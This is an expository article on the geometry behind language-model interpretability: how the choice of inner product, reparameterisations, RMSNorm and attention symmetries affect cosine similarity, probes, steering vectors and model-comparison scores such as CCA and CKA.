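# What inner products, cosine similarity, PCA, t-SNE and manifold methods assume about language-model representations

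## Vectors, inner products and distances in a language model

A large language model turns text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and does nearly all of its computing on them. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside such models, therefore often uses geometry. Researchers measure the angle between two vectors to judge whether a model treats two words as similar. They look for a direction that separates French text from English, or project vectors with thousands of dimensions onto two to see which inputs cluster. These methods all need a definition of length, angle or distance. The vectors alone do not determine one, so researchers have to choose it. They usually do so by default, by calling the standard cosine or distance function in a software library.

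### Where the vectors sit

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how vectors move through one. Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table, called its token embedding. Attention layers, which carry information between token positions, then alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. Each layer takes its input from a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to that vector. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

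After the last layer, the vector at the final position has to yield a prediction. This vector is the context embedding, written λ, and it depends on the whole text so far. For every token y in its vocabulary the model also stores an unembedding γ_y, a list of the same length d. The dot product λ·γ_y (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up) gives a score for that token, the logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

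P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ_y) / Σ_y' exp(λ·γ_y')

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose d = 2, λ = (2, 1), and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembeddings (1, 0) for "king", (0, 1) for "queen" and (0, 0) for "the". The logits are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

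If only two tokens are in play, the denominator cancels:

log [P(queen | λ) / P(king | λ)] = λ·(γ_queen − γ_king)

So the difference between two unembeddings settles how the model divides its probability between those two tokens. That fact will matter below.

The unembedding does not simply undo the token embedding. Elhage and colleagues explain why using a transformer with no layers, where the token embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If the unembedding merely undid the embedding, the model would predict "Barack" again after "Barack".

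The softmax formula takes dot products only between a context embedding and an unembedding, never between two context embeddings or two unembeddings. The formula alone therefore doesn't justify computing the cosine between the context embeddings of two sentences, though doing so may still be sensible.

### What an inner product adds

In a vector space with no added structure, one can add vectors and multiply them by numbers. These operations are enough to define straight lines, midpoints, parallel lines, and subspaces such as a line or plane through the origin. One can also say that one vector is twice as long as another if both lie on the same line through the origin. But one cannot compare the lengths of vectors on different lines, measure the angle between them, or find the point on a line nearest to a given point.

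For those one needs an inner product. Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong (2019), in their textbook *Mathematics for Machine Learning*, keep the two stages in separate chapters, first vector spaces and then the geometry that an inner product induces. On lists of d numbers, every inner product has the form

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy = Σ_ij x_i M_ij y_j

where M is a d-by-d matrix that is symmetric (M_ij = M_ji) and positive definite (xᵀMx is above zero for every x other than the zero vector). If M is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is the ordinary dot product. Once M is fixed, the rest follows:

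- The length of x is ‖x‖ = √⟨x, x⟩.
- The angle ω between x and y satisfies cos ω = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), and the two are orthogonal when ⟨x, y⟩ = 0.
- The projection of x onto the line through b, meaning the nearest point on that line, is (⟨x, b⟩ / ⟨b, b⟩) b.

The angle between two vectors can depend strongly on M. For example, if x = (1, 1), y = (−1, 1), and M is diagonal with entries m and 1, then ⟨x, y⟩ = 1 − m, both squared lengths are 1 + m, and the cosine is (1 − m) / (1 + m).

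| m | Length of x and of y | Angle between them | Distance from x to y | Projection of x onto the line through y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dot product) | 1.41 | 90° | 2.00 | the zero vector |
| 2 | 1.73 | 109.5° | 2.83 | −⅓ y |
| ⅓ | 1.15 | 60° | 1.15 | ½ y |

The row with m = 2 is an example from the textbook. With m = ⅓, the origin and the two points form an equilateral triangle. With m = 0.01, the angle shrinks to about 11 degrees, and with a very large m it approaches 180 degrees. The coordinates of both vectors stay the same in every case. If the vectors stood for two concepts, a researcher could report them as unrelated, rather similar or nearly opposite, depending on the value of m, which the vectors do not determine.

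Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training does not determine the inner product. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities, and some changes of coordinates alter the angles between vectors without changing any probability. The paper proposes a particular M, the causal inner product, on other grounds.

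An inner product also gives a distance, d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖, which is a metric. A metric is a rule for distances that satisfies three conditions: the distance is zero from a point to itself and positive between different points, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Many metrics do not come from an inner product. For example, the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, gives distances but no angles. Some other measures of difference are not metrics. KL divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, generally changes when the two distributions are swapped.

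### Displacements and probes

Researchers extract two kinds of "direction" from a model, which are easy to confuse because software stores each as a list of d numbers.

A displacement is the difference between two of the model's internal vectors, called activations. For example, one can run a model on "He is the" and on "She is the", subtract the first activation from the second, and average the differences over many such pairs. Adding the result to another activation to change the model's output is a form of steering.

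A linear probe uses a list of weights w to predict a property from an activation h. The usual version is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the property is present as σ(w·h + b), where b is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe how displacements and probes change when a change of coordinates replaces every activation h with Ah, for some invertible matrix A. A displacement v = h₂ − h₁ becomes Ah₂ − Ah₁ = Av. For the probe to give the same readings as before, its new weights w' must satisfy w'ᵀAh = wᵀh for every h, so w' = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. If the change of coordinates also adds a constant vector to every activation, that vector cancels out of the displacement,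 and adjusting the probe's bias b keeps its readings the same.

The displacement and the probe behave like the distance and the price per unit of distance for a taxi journey. A journey of 5 kilometres at 2 euros per kilometre costs 10 euros. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies the number for the distance by 1,000 and divides the price per unit by 1,000, so the fare is still 10 euros.

In two dimensions, suppose A doubles the first coordinate, and a displacement and a probe both start as (1, 1). The displacement becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (½, 1). The probe's output on the displacement is 2 both before and after, but the cosine between their lists of coordinates drops from 1 to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Whether a steering vector points the same way as a probe therefore depends on the choice of inner product.

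A choice of M matches each probe w with the displacement M⁻¹w, because ⟨M⁻¹w, h⟩ = wᵀh. When M is the identity, the probe and the displacement have the same coordinates, which is probably why people overlook the conversion. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, without extra structure such as M, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that works consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates is the one that sends every probe to zero. They also cite published work that adds probe weights and steering vectors to activations interchangeably and compares them by cosine.

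In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe w to an activation h a "type mismatch" and say it is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean (the geometry of the ordinary dot product). The method can still work, because adding t times w to h changes the probe's score from w·h to w·h + t(w·w), which is an increase for any positive t. What else the addition changes is an open question.

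The softmax formula contains the same pairing. The difference γ_queen − γ_king acts as a probe on the context embedding λ, because its dot product with λ gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". A difference between two context embeddings is a displacement.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this research rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 formulation: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature here is any property of the input that researchers try to measure or change, such as language, sentiment or grammatical number. The survey found 5 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

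The phrase covers at least three ideas, which the 2024 paper by Park and colleagues separates. The first is that pairs such as king/queen and man/woman differ along one shared direction, the second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others. The log-odds formula above connects the first two. If all the male–female pairs of unembeddings differ in the same direction, a single probe measures the gender of the next word for every pair, up to a positive factor that may vary from pair to pair.

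Evidence for linear structure is mixed and depends on what is tested. Lee and colleagues write that vector arithmetic on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogy questions ("a is to b as c is to what?") but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers probed for "my piece" against "your piece" instead, so the model did represent the pieces linearly, but by owner rather than by colour.

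Language models also appear to place the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, which no single direction captures. This is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, but not against the weak version, that some features are. The survey points out that the weak version is hard to refute, because one can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". It recommends that each claim specify its model, layer, feature and dataset, and state whether the model uses the feature or the feature can only be decoded.

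The softmax formula describes only the model's final step, so theorems that start from it hold for the last layer. Yet experiments often find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for this.

Yao and colleagues observe that none of the three ideas needs an inner product. The usual evidence for these ideas does depend on one. Researchers report a small angle as evidence that two concepts are similar, and a right angle as evidence that they are independent. To show that the months lie on a circle, they need all twelve to be about equally far from a centre, but stretching one coordinate turns the circle into an ellipse, which is still a closed loop. Someone who wants to use such findings to detect or change what a model is doing would want to know which are facts about the model and which result from the choice of M.

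### Curved shapes and flat pictures

A manifold is a shape that looks flat when seen closely enough, as a short piece of a circle looks like a straight line. If a model's vectors for some concept lie on a curved manifold, the straight line between two of them may pass through a region that contains none of the model's vectors. For example, if the months were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the midpoint between January and July would be the centre, where there is no month. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore treats the linear representation hypothesis as a geometric assumption, and notes that the effects of steering along straight lines are less clear where that assumption fails.

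Researchers can't look at thousands of dimensions directly, so they use dimensionality reduction, which replaces each long vector with a short one, often just two numbers to plot. This works well when a few dimensions hold most of the information, which is sometimes the case. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. But reduction usually distorts some of the distances between points. For example, a space of 1,000 dimensions can hold 1,001 points that are all equally far from one another, while a flat plot can hold only three.

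## Which geometric facts survive a change of coordinates

A reparameterisation is a change to a model's internal vectors or weights that leaves every output probability the same. If a reparameterisation changes the cosine between two vectors, that cosine depends on how the weights encode the computation and can't be determined from the model's outputs alone. Some parts of the network allow more reparameterisations than others.

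### Free changes at the softmax

Adding the same vector c to every unembedding doesn't change the output probabilities. Each logit λ·γ_y becomes λ·γ_y + λ·c, and since λ·c is the same for all tokens, it cancels in the softmax. In the earlier example, λ was (2, 1) and the unembeddings of "king", "queen" and "the" were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding c = (3, 3) turns them into (4, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 3). The logits rise from 2, 1 and 0 to 11, 10 and 9, so the probabilities stay the same, but the cosine between "king" and "queen" goes from 0 to 0.96.

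Shifting every context embedding λ by the same vector t changes the model's output probabilities, because it adds t·γ_y to the logit of token y, and this amount normally differs from token to token. So the origin matters for context embeddings, though not for unembeddings.

One can also multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix A and every context embedding by A⁻ᵀ. The two matrices cancel in every logit:

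(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ_y) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ_y = λ·γ_y

For example, let A turn (a, b) into (a + b, b). "King" stays at (1, 0), "queen" moves to (1, 1), and λ becomes (2, −1). The logits are still 2, 1 and 0, but the angle between "king" and "queen" shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees.

Under a mild condition, there are no other free changes. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out the theorem, which goes by the name of linear identifiability. Suppose two models of the same width d give the same probabilities for every input x, and write λ′ and γ′ for the second model's vectors. Pick a reference token y₀. The log-odds of any token y against y₀ must agree:

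λ(x)·(γ_y − γ_y₀) = λ′(x)·(γ′_y − γ′_y₀)

We can choose d tokens for which the differences γ_y − γ_y₀ are linearly independent and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. The same tokens give a matrix L′ for the second model. Then Lᵀλ(x) = L′ᵀλ′(x), so λ(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀλ′(x). The same matrix, L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ, converts the second model's context embeddings into the first's for every input. The condition, known as diversity, is that the context embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span the whole space. Language models easily meet the requirement on unembedding differences because they have many more tokens than dimensions.

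*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different widths. Some parts of a context embedding may then never affect a logit, and two equivalent models can differ in any way in those parts, including nonlinearly. A linear map still connects the parts that do affect the logits. Under suitable conditions, certain linear properties therefore hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. One example is the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Invertible linear maps keep parallel lines parallel but can change angles, so two concepts may be at right angles in one model and not in another.

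### RMSNorm and the residual stream

These theorems treat the context embedding as an arbitrary function of the text. A function that returns A⁻ᵀλ in place of λ always exists, but a real transformer may have no weights that produce it. The main obstacle is normalisation. Widely used models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 apply an operation called RMSNorm to the residual stream before each layer and before the unembedding:

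RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The denominator is the Euclidean length of x divided by √d. The gains g are learned numbers, one per coordinate, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. We can fold the gains into the next weight matrix W by multiplying each of its columns by the matching gain. The next layer then receives √d · Wx / ‖x‖.

Suppose we replace every residual vector x with Ax and try to compensate by replacing W with WA⁻¹. The layer now receives √d · WA⁻¹Ax / ‖Ax‖ = √d · Wx / ‖Ax‖. A cancels in the numerator, but no choice of weights can remove it from the denominator. The result equals the original for every x only if A preserves all lengths, which means A is a rotation, a reflection, or a combination of the two.

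Uniform scaling also preserves the output of root mean square normalization. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that multiplying the input by a positive constant does not change the output, because the method divides the input by its length, which is multiplied by the same constant.

The rotation has to run through the entire network, because every layer adds its output to the same running vector, the residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that a model's outputs stay exactly the same if one rotates the token embeddings and everything the layers add to the residual stream, then undoes the rotation wherever a layer takes its input and at the unembedding. To compress models, they rotated the internal vectors so that the least important directions lined up with single coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. Llama-2 70B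 lost up to 25% of its parameters this way and kept 99% of its performance on zero-shot tasks.

Some models instead use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from other directions. Ashkboos and colleagues convert such a model into an RMSNorm model by folding the subtraction into the preceding weights.

Folding the gains affects which rotations are allowed. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only rotations left are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. In five public models, no two coordinates had the same gains throughout the network. Whether individual coordinates of the residual stream are special therefore depends on whether one counts the folded model as the same model.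 Even reordering and sign flips can invalidate a claim such as "coordinate 17 encodes sentiment". When Sweeney applied them, the effects of steering stayed the same to within 0.0001, but the lists of the ten most important coordinates before and after had no coordinates in common.

RMSNorm is the best architectural argument for using Euclidean geometry in the residual stream. The model computes a Euclidean length at every layer, and any change of coordinates that the weights can absorb without changing the model's outputs preserves angles. However, the weights after the normalisation amplify some directions and shrink others almost to zero, so two changes to the residual stream can have the same Euclidean length and very different effects on the output.

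### Queries and keys

Inside an attention head, many more changes of coordinates leave the model's output unchanged. From the normalised vector x at each position, a head computes a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K x. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives the attention score, which determines how much information flows between the two. Replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix Λ, leaves every score unchanged, just as A and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the logits. The head's value matrix, which determines what information moves, and its output matrix, which writes the result to the residual stream, can be changed together in the same way. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that for standard attention, apart from degenerate cases, these two kinds of change and reordering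 the heads are the only changes to the weights that leave the output the same.

Many models, including Llama and Qwen, encode word order with rotary position embeddings. These group the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Λ must then commute with all those rotations. Yao and colleagues show that when each pair rotates at its own speed, Λ can still rotate every pair and rescale it by its own factor. Rescaling the pairs by different factors changes the angles between keys, so their cosine similarities still depend on the choice of coordinates.

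Some recent models apply RMSNorm to the queries and keys themselves. As *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) explains, this stops the size of a token's vector from directly controlling the length of its query or key. Rescaling W_Q and W_K also no longer has any effect. But if queries and keys have separate gains, doubling a query gain and halving the matching key gain can change the cosines between keys without changing any score. With rotary embeddings, both coordinates of a pair have to change together.

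Yao and colleagues give a practical case. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them, but the cache can take up a lot of memory on long texts. A method called KeyDiff decides which entries to delete by computing cosines between the keys in a head, on the idea that a key similar to the others is redundant. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we divide the second coordinate of every key by 10 and multiply the second coordinate of every query by 10, these keys become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their cosine is then 0.98, so they look like near-duplicates. But the query (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), which still gives the first key a score of 2 and the second a score of 0. Two models with identical outputs could therefore delete different tokens from the cache.

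KeyDiff may work well on the models people actually use, and Yao and colleagues do not dispute its performance. Their objection is to explaining that performance by the geometry of the keys. They also propose a distance that avoids the problem:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the model's queries

This is the average squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other. If a change of coordinates multiplies the queries by Λ, it turns Ω into ΛΩΛᵀ and multiplies the key difference by Λ⁻ᵀ. These factors cancel, so the distance stays the same. When the queries spread equally in all directions, Ω is a multiple of the identity and the distance is proportional to Euclidean distance.

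Measurements on weights have the same weakness. To shrink a model, engineers sometimes rank its attention heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in the weights, and delete the lowest-ranked heads. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c doesn't change the model's outputs, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) applied this rescaling to a small language model that classifies sentences by sentiment. The two versions made the same predictions, yet the ranking picked different heads for 4 of the 22 deletions. After the deletions, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing. This was the largest of 14 such tests.

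### Three groups of coordinate changes

Yao and colleagues turn these observations into a general rule. A researcher should state under which coordinate changes a finding is supposed to hold, and that set must include every free change the architecture allows at the point of measurement. They consider three sets, each of which forms a group, meaning that undoing a change or combining two changes gives another change in the set:

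- Affine changes replace h with Ah + t, for any invertible matrix A and any vector t.
- Similarities are affine changes in which A is a rotation times a positive scale factor.
- Isometries are similarities with a scale factor of 1.

The table gives their results for common quantities. CCA and CKA are scores for comparing two models.

| Quantity | Survives affine changes | Survives similarities | Survives isometries |
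|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and span of centred activations | yes | yes | yes |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| Cosine between two displacements | no | yes | yes |
| Leading principal subspace | no | yes | yes |
| Intrinsic dimension, estimated from neighbour distances | no | yes | yes |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes |
| Nearest neighbours | no | yes | yes |
| Distances and lengths of displacements | no | no | yes |

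In an RMSNorm model with folded gains, the residual stream can be rotated or uniformly scaled without changing the model's function, provided the weights are adjusted to match. Every row except the last can therefore describe a fact about the function. Ratios of distances also survive, because uniform scaling cancels out. For queries and keys, only the first two rows survive. The linear identifiability theorem also supports only those two rows, because it guarantees only that models agree up to an invertible linear map.

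The row on cosines refers to displacements, which are differences between activations, so a shift t cancels out. Moving the origin changes the cosine between two raw activations, unless the researcher first subtracts the mean activation.

An analysis with several steps can lack an invariance that one of its steps has. Affine changes of coordinates do not alter the results of CCA, but they can alter those of its variant SVCCA. SVCCA discards low-variance directions before applying CCA, and rescaling the coordinates can change which directions it discards.

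### Comparing whole models

Researchers often want to know whether two models represent the same inputs similarly. The models may have different widths, so researchers can't simply subtract one model's vectors from the other's. Instead, they run both models on the same n inputs, collect the activations in matrices X and Y with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each model such that the projections of the inputs onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs the same way, requiring the new projections to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Researchers often average the correlations into one score. A score of 1 means that a linear map turns one representation into the other.

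Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts within each model. It takes the dot product between every pair of inputs and then measures how well the two resulting tables agree. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Neighbour overlap also stays within each model at first. It lists the nearest neighbours of each input in both models and reports what share of them the lists have in common.

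CCA scores don't change under any invertible linear map, so they can't distinguish representations when there are too few inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that no score with this property can tell representations apart if they have at least as many dimensions as inputs and no input's vector is a linear combination of the others. Under those conditions, some invertible linear map turns one representation's vectors into the other's. For example, with 1,000 sentences and a model of width 4,096, CCA would report a perfect match even with random vectors of the same width.

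Kornblith and colleagues also tested the scores on ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the matching layer 99.3% of the time, while average CCA did so 1.4% of the time. On transformers, however, all the scores did reasonably well, so the case against CCA is weaker there. CKA is also not neutral, because it gives more weight to directions with more variance.

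The choice of group can determine whether representations count as matching before anyone collects data. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, different models converge on a shared representation of the world. Yao and colleagues point out that if any linear map counts as agreement, convergence on a small sample is nearly automatic, while if all distances must match, models with different widths and training can hardly ever agree. Existing tests mostly use groups between these extremes, close to the similarity group.

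### Models with similar outputs

Linear identifiability requires exactly equal outputs, which separately trained models never have. Whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations depends on how one measures closeness between outputs. Nielsen and colleagues show that a small KL divergence, the usual measure, doesn't guarantee it. They start from a model whose context embeddings form clusters, each pointing towards the unembedding of its most likely token. They build a second model by shuffling the unembeddings and moving each cluster along with its token. As the unembeddings get longer, both models put nearly all the probability on the same token for every input, and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. But the clusters are now arranged differently, and no linear map takes the second model's embeddings back to the first's.

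In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a different measure does work. They shift each model's unembeddings so that these average to zero, which removes the freedom to add a constant vector. The squared logit distance D² is then the sum of squared differences between the two models' logits, averaged over inputs. They show that

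average CCA ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ)

where d is the width and μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. A small logit distance therefore implies representations that are close to linearly equivalent, unless some direction hardly affects the logits at all. They also prove that a concept which a linear probe can find in one model remains approximately findable in the other.

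A small KL divergence limits the logit distance D if every token has probability at least τ. In that case, D² is at most the KL divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the bound useless in practice.

The difference shows up in distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On a small artificial dataset, students were 99.9% accurate whichever measure they trained on, but their average CCA with the teacher was 0.58 when trained on KL divergence and 0.999 when trained on logits. On bird images, linear probes for attributes such as crest colour did only slightly better on the KL-trained students than the 3% expected from guessing. None of these experiments used language models, and the theorems cover only the final layer. Still, the results are a reason not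 to assume that what a probe can read from the teacher can also be read from the student just because their answers match.

### One trained model and many

Someone might object that equivalent weights are irrelevant, because training produces one particular set of weights and the angles in it are real. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they regard such an angle as a fact about those weights and the training run that produced them. They think a researcher who wants to claim more should show that the angle recurs across random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The narrower fact is enough for some purposes, such as when a company uses a probe to monitor one deployed model and needs it to work only on that model.

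The angles in a trained model seem to be partly a reproducible result of the training method, because training does not treat equivalent weights alike. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves that no standard training algorithm keeps two equivalent models equivalent when both use the same learning rate. In one experiment, rescaling pairs of matrices in a partly trained model of 124 million parameters barely changed its error at first, but after further training its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 points higher than that of the unaltered model. Kornblith and colleagues note that stretching a network's activations changes how gradient descent proceeds, whereas rotating them does not if the starting weights favour no direction. They also found that the directions with the most variance were similar in image networks trained from different random seeds.

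If an angle were the same across many training seeds, researchers could attribute it to the combination of architecture, data and training method, and expect to find it in other models trained the same way. It still would not be a property of the function the model computes, because one could always construct a model that computes the same function but lacks that angle.

Sweeney found this regularity in single coordinates mainly between models fine-tuned from the same base, where 96% to 100% of the residual stream's coordinates stayed in the same position. For separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no matching of all the coordinates remained valid on new text, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had stable counterparts. Those pairs differed in more than their seeds, so a cleaner test would train the same model several times, changing only the seed.

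## Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) traces its popularity to document search in the 1970s, when a system called SMART represented each text by its word counts. A long article has higher counts than a short one on the same subject, so its vector is longer, but the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the system could match them. Researchers later applied the measure to vectors from neural networks, where length can have different causes. By April 2025, the text-embedding services of OpenAI and Google returned vectors already scaled to length one.

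### Centring, scaling and multiplying

The calculation has up to three steps, and each brings in an assumption.

The first step, which many researchers skip, is to centre the vectors by subtracting the average vector of some dataset. Moving the zero point can change a cosine a lot, as adding (3, 3) to "king" and "queen" did earlier. Researchers who centre assume that the average is a sensible zero point, and their results depend on the choice of dataset, while those who skip this step assume that the model's own origin is a sensible zero point.

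The second step divides each vector by its length, which assumes that length doesn't matter for the comparison. The third multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This is the ordinary dot product, so it assumes that M, the matrix that defines the inner product, is the identity.

A different operation, subtracting from each vector the average of its own coordinates, turns the cosine into a correlation coefficient. This makes little difference for text embeddings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders (models that turn a text into one vector). Cosine and correlation differed by no more than 0.0002 in how well they agreed with the datasets' similarity labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

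### Distance between unit vectors

If x and y both have length one, their squared Euclidean distance is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y = 2 − 2 cos θ

so 1 − cos θ = ½‖x − y‖². A higher cosine always means a shorter distance, and a search for nearest neighbours returns the same list with either measure.

Without scaling to unit length, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank vectors differently. For the query (1, 0), cosine similarity ranks (10, 1) above (0.5, 0.5), with values of 0.995 and 0.71. Euclidean distance reverses the order because (10, 1) is 9.06 away and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.71 away.

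People often call 1 − cos θ the "cosine distance", but it is not a metric, because it breaks the triangle inequality. For three directions in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of 0.29, so the two steps add up to 0.59, while the direct distance is 1. The blog post *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality* gives another example, found by generating random points on a sphere, in which steps of 0.085 and 0.144 connect two points whose direct distance is 0.356. The angle θ satisfies the inequality, since it is the length of the shortest path along the unit sphere. So does the Euclidean distance between unit vectors. Search software that uses the triangle inequality to skip candidates can therefore use either of these, but not 1 − cos θ.

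The post also questions whether similarity of meaning should obey the triangle inequality. A lion is similar to a king, which it symbolizes, and to a house cat, but a king and a house cat have little in common.

### What length can mean

The length of a context embedding affects how confident the prediction is. In the earlier example, λ = (2, 1) gave "king", "queen" and "the" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling λ to (4, 2) doubles every logit, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The cosine between the two context embeddings is 1, although the second prediction is much more confident.

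In a model with a final RMSNorm, if we fold the gains into the unembeddings, every context embedding has length √d, so cosine similarity loses no information by ignoring length. Length still matters earlier, in the residual stream. Each layer normalises the vector it reads, but adds its output to the vector as it was before normalisation. The same output turns a short vector further than a long one, so two residual vectors with a cosine of 1 can point in different directions after the next layer.

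The best-studied case is word2vec, an older and simpler model. Its skip-gram method gives each word one fixed vector, trained to predict the words around it. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, trained vectors this way and computed each word's information gain, the KL divergence between the distribution of words near it and the distribution of words in the whole text. The word "the" gives almost no information about which words are nearby, and its information gain was 0.04. The rare word "rajonas" had the highest, at 11.31. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a linear fit between information gain and squared vector length explained 83% of the variance.

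Rare words could produce such a pattern by chance, because a few occurrences give a noisy distribution that looks far from average. Oyama and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each word's value came from its frequency and subtracted that. A randomly chosen proper noun had a longer vector than a randomly chosen verb about 66% of the time before the correction, and a higher score 84% of the time after it. Comparing corrected squared lengths also identified the more general word in pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin" with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

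Their explanation starts from the approximation

2 × information gain ≈ (u − ū)ᵀ G (u − ū)

where u is the word's vector, ū the average word vector and G the covariance matrix of the vectors the method uses for surrounding words. So the theory concerns length from the average, with G as the inner product, and the plain Euclidean length works because it happens to follow this quantity closely. The same derivation applies to any softmax output layer. In RoBERTa and Llama 2 the relation held approximately, but less clearly than for word2vec. There the authors measured length from the context embedding whose predictions were closest to the overall word distribution, not from zero.

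Vector length can carry information even when a model is trained with a cosine-based loss. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) explain why in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its cosine with any other vector, so the gradient of the loss is always perpendicular to the vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem a perpendicular step makes the vector longer. Kinds of input that appear often in training receive more of these steps and end up with longer vectors. In image networks trained this way on one set of photographs, photographs from another set had shorter vectors, so length was a rough sign of how familiar an input was, which cosine similarity ignores.

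Whether vector length is worth keeping depends on the task. In *Beyond the Unit Hypersphere*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained search models that score each document against a query, and varied whether training divided the score by the query's length, the document's length, both or neither. For a given query, the query's length multiplies every score equally, so only document length can change the ranking. When they fine-tuned the retrieval model Contriever, keeping document length raised its score on a benchmark of reasoning-heavy searches from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100. On data closer to the training set, the score rose only from 57.0 to 57.5. Keeping length did not help with judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

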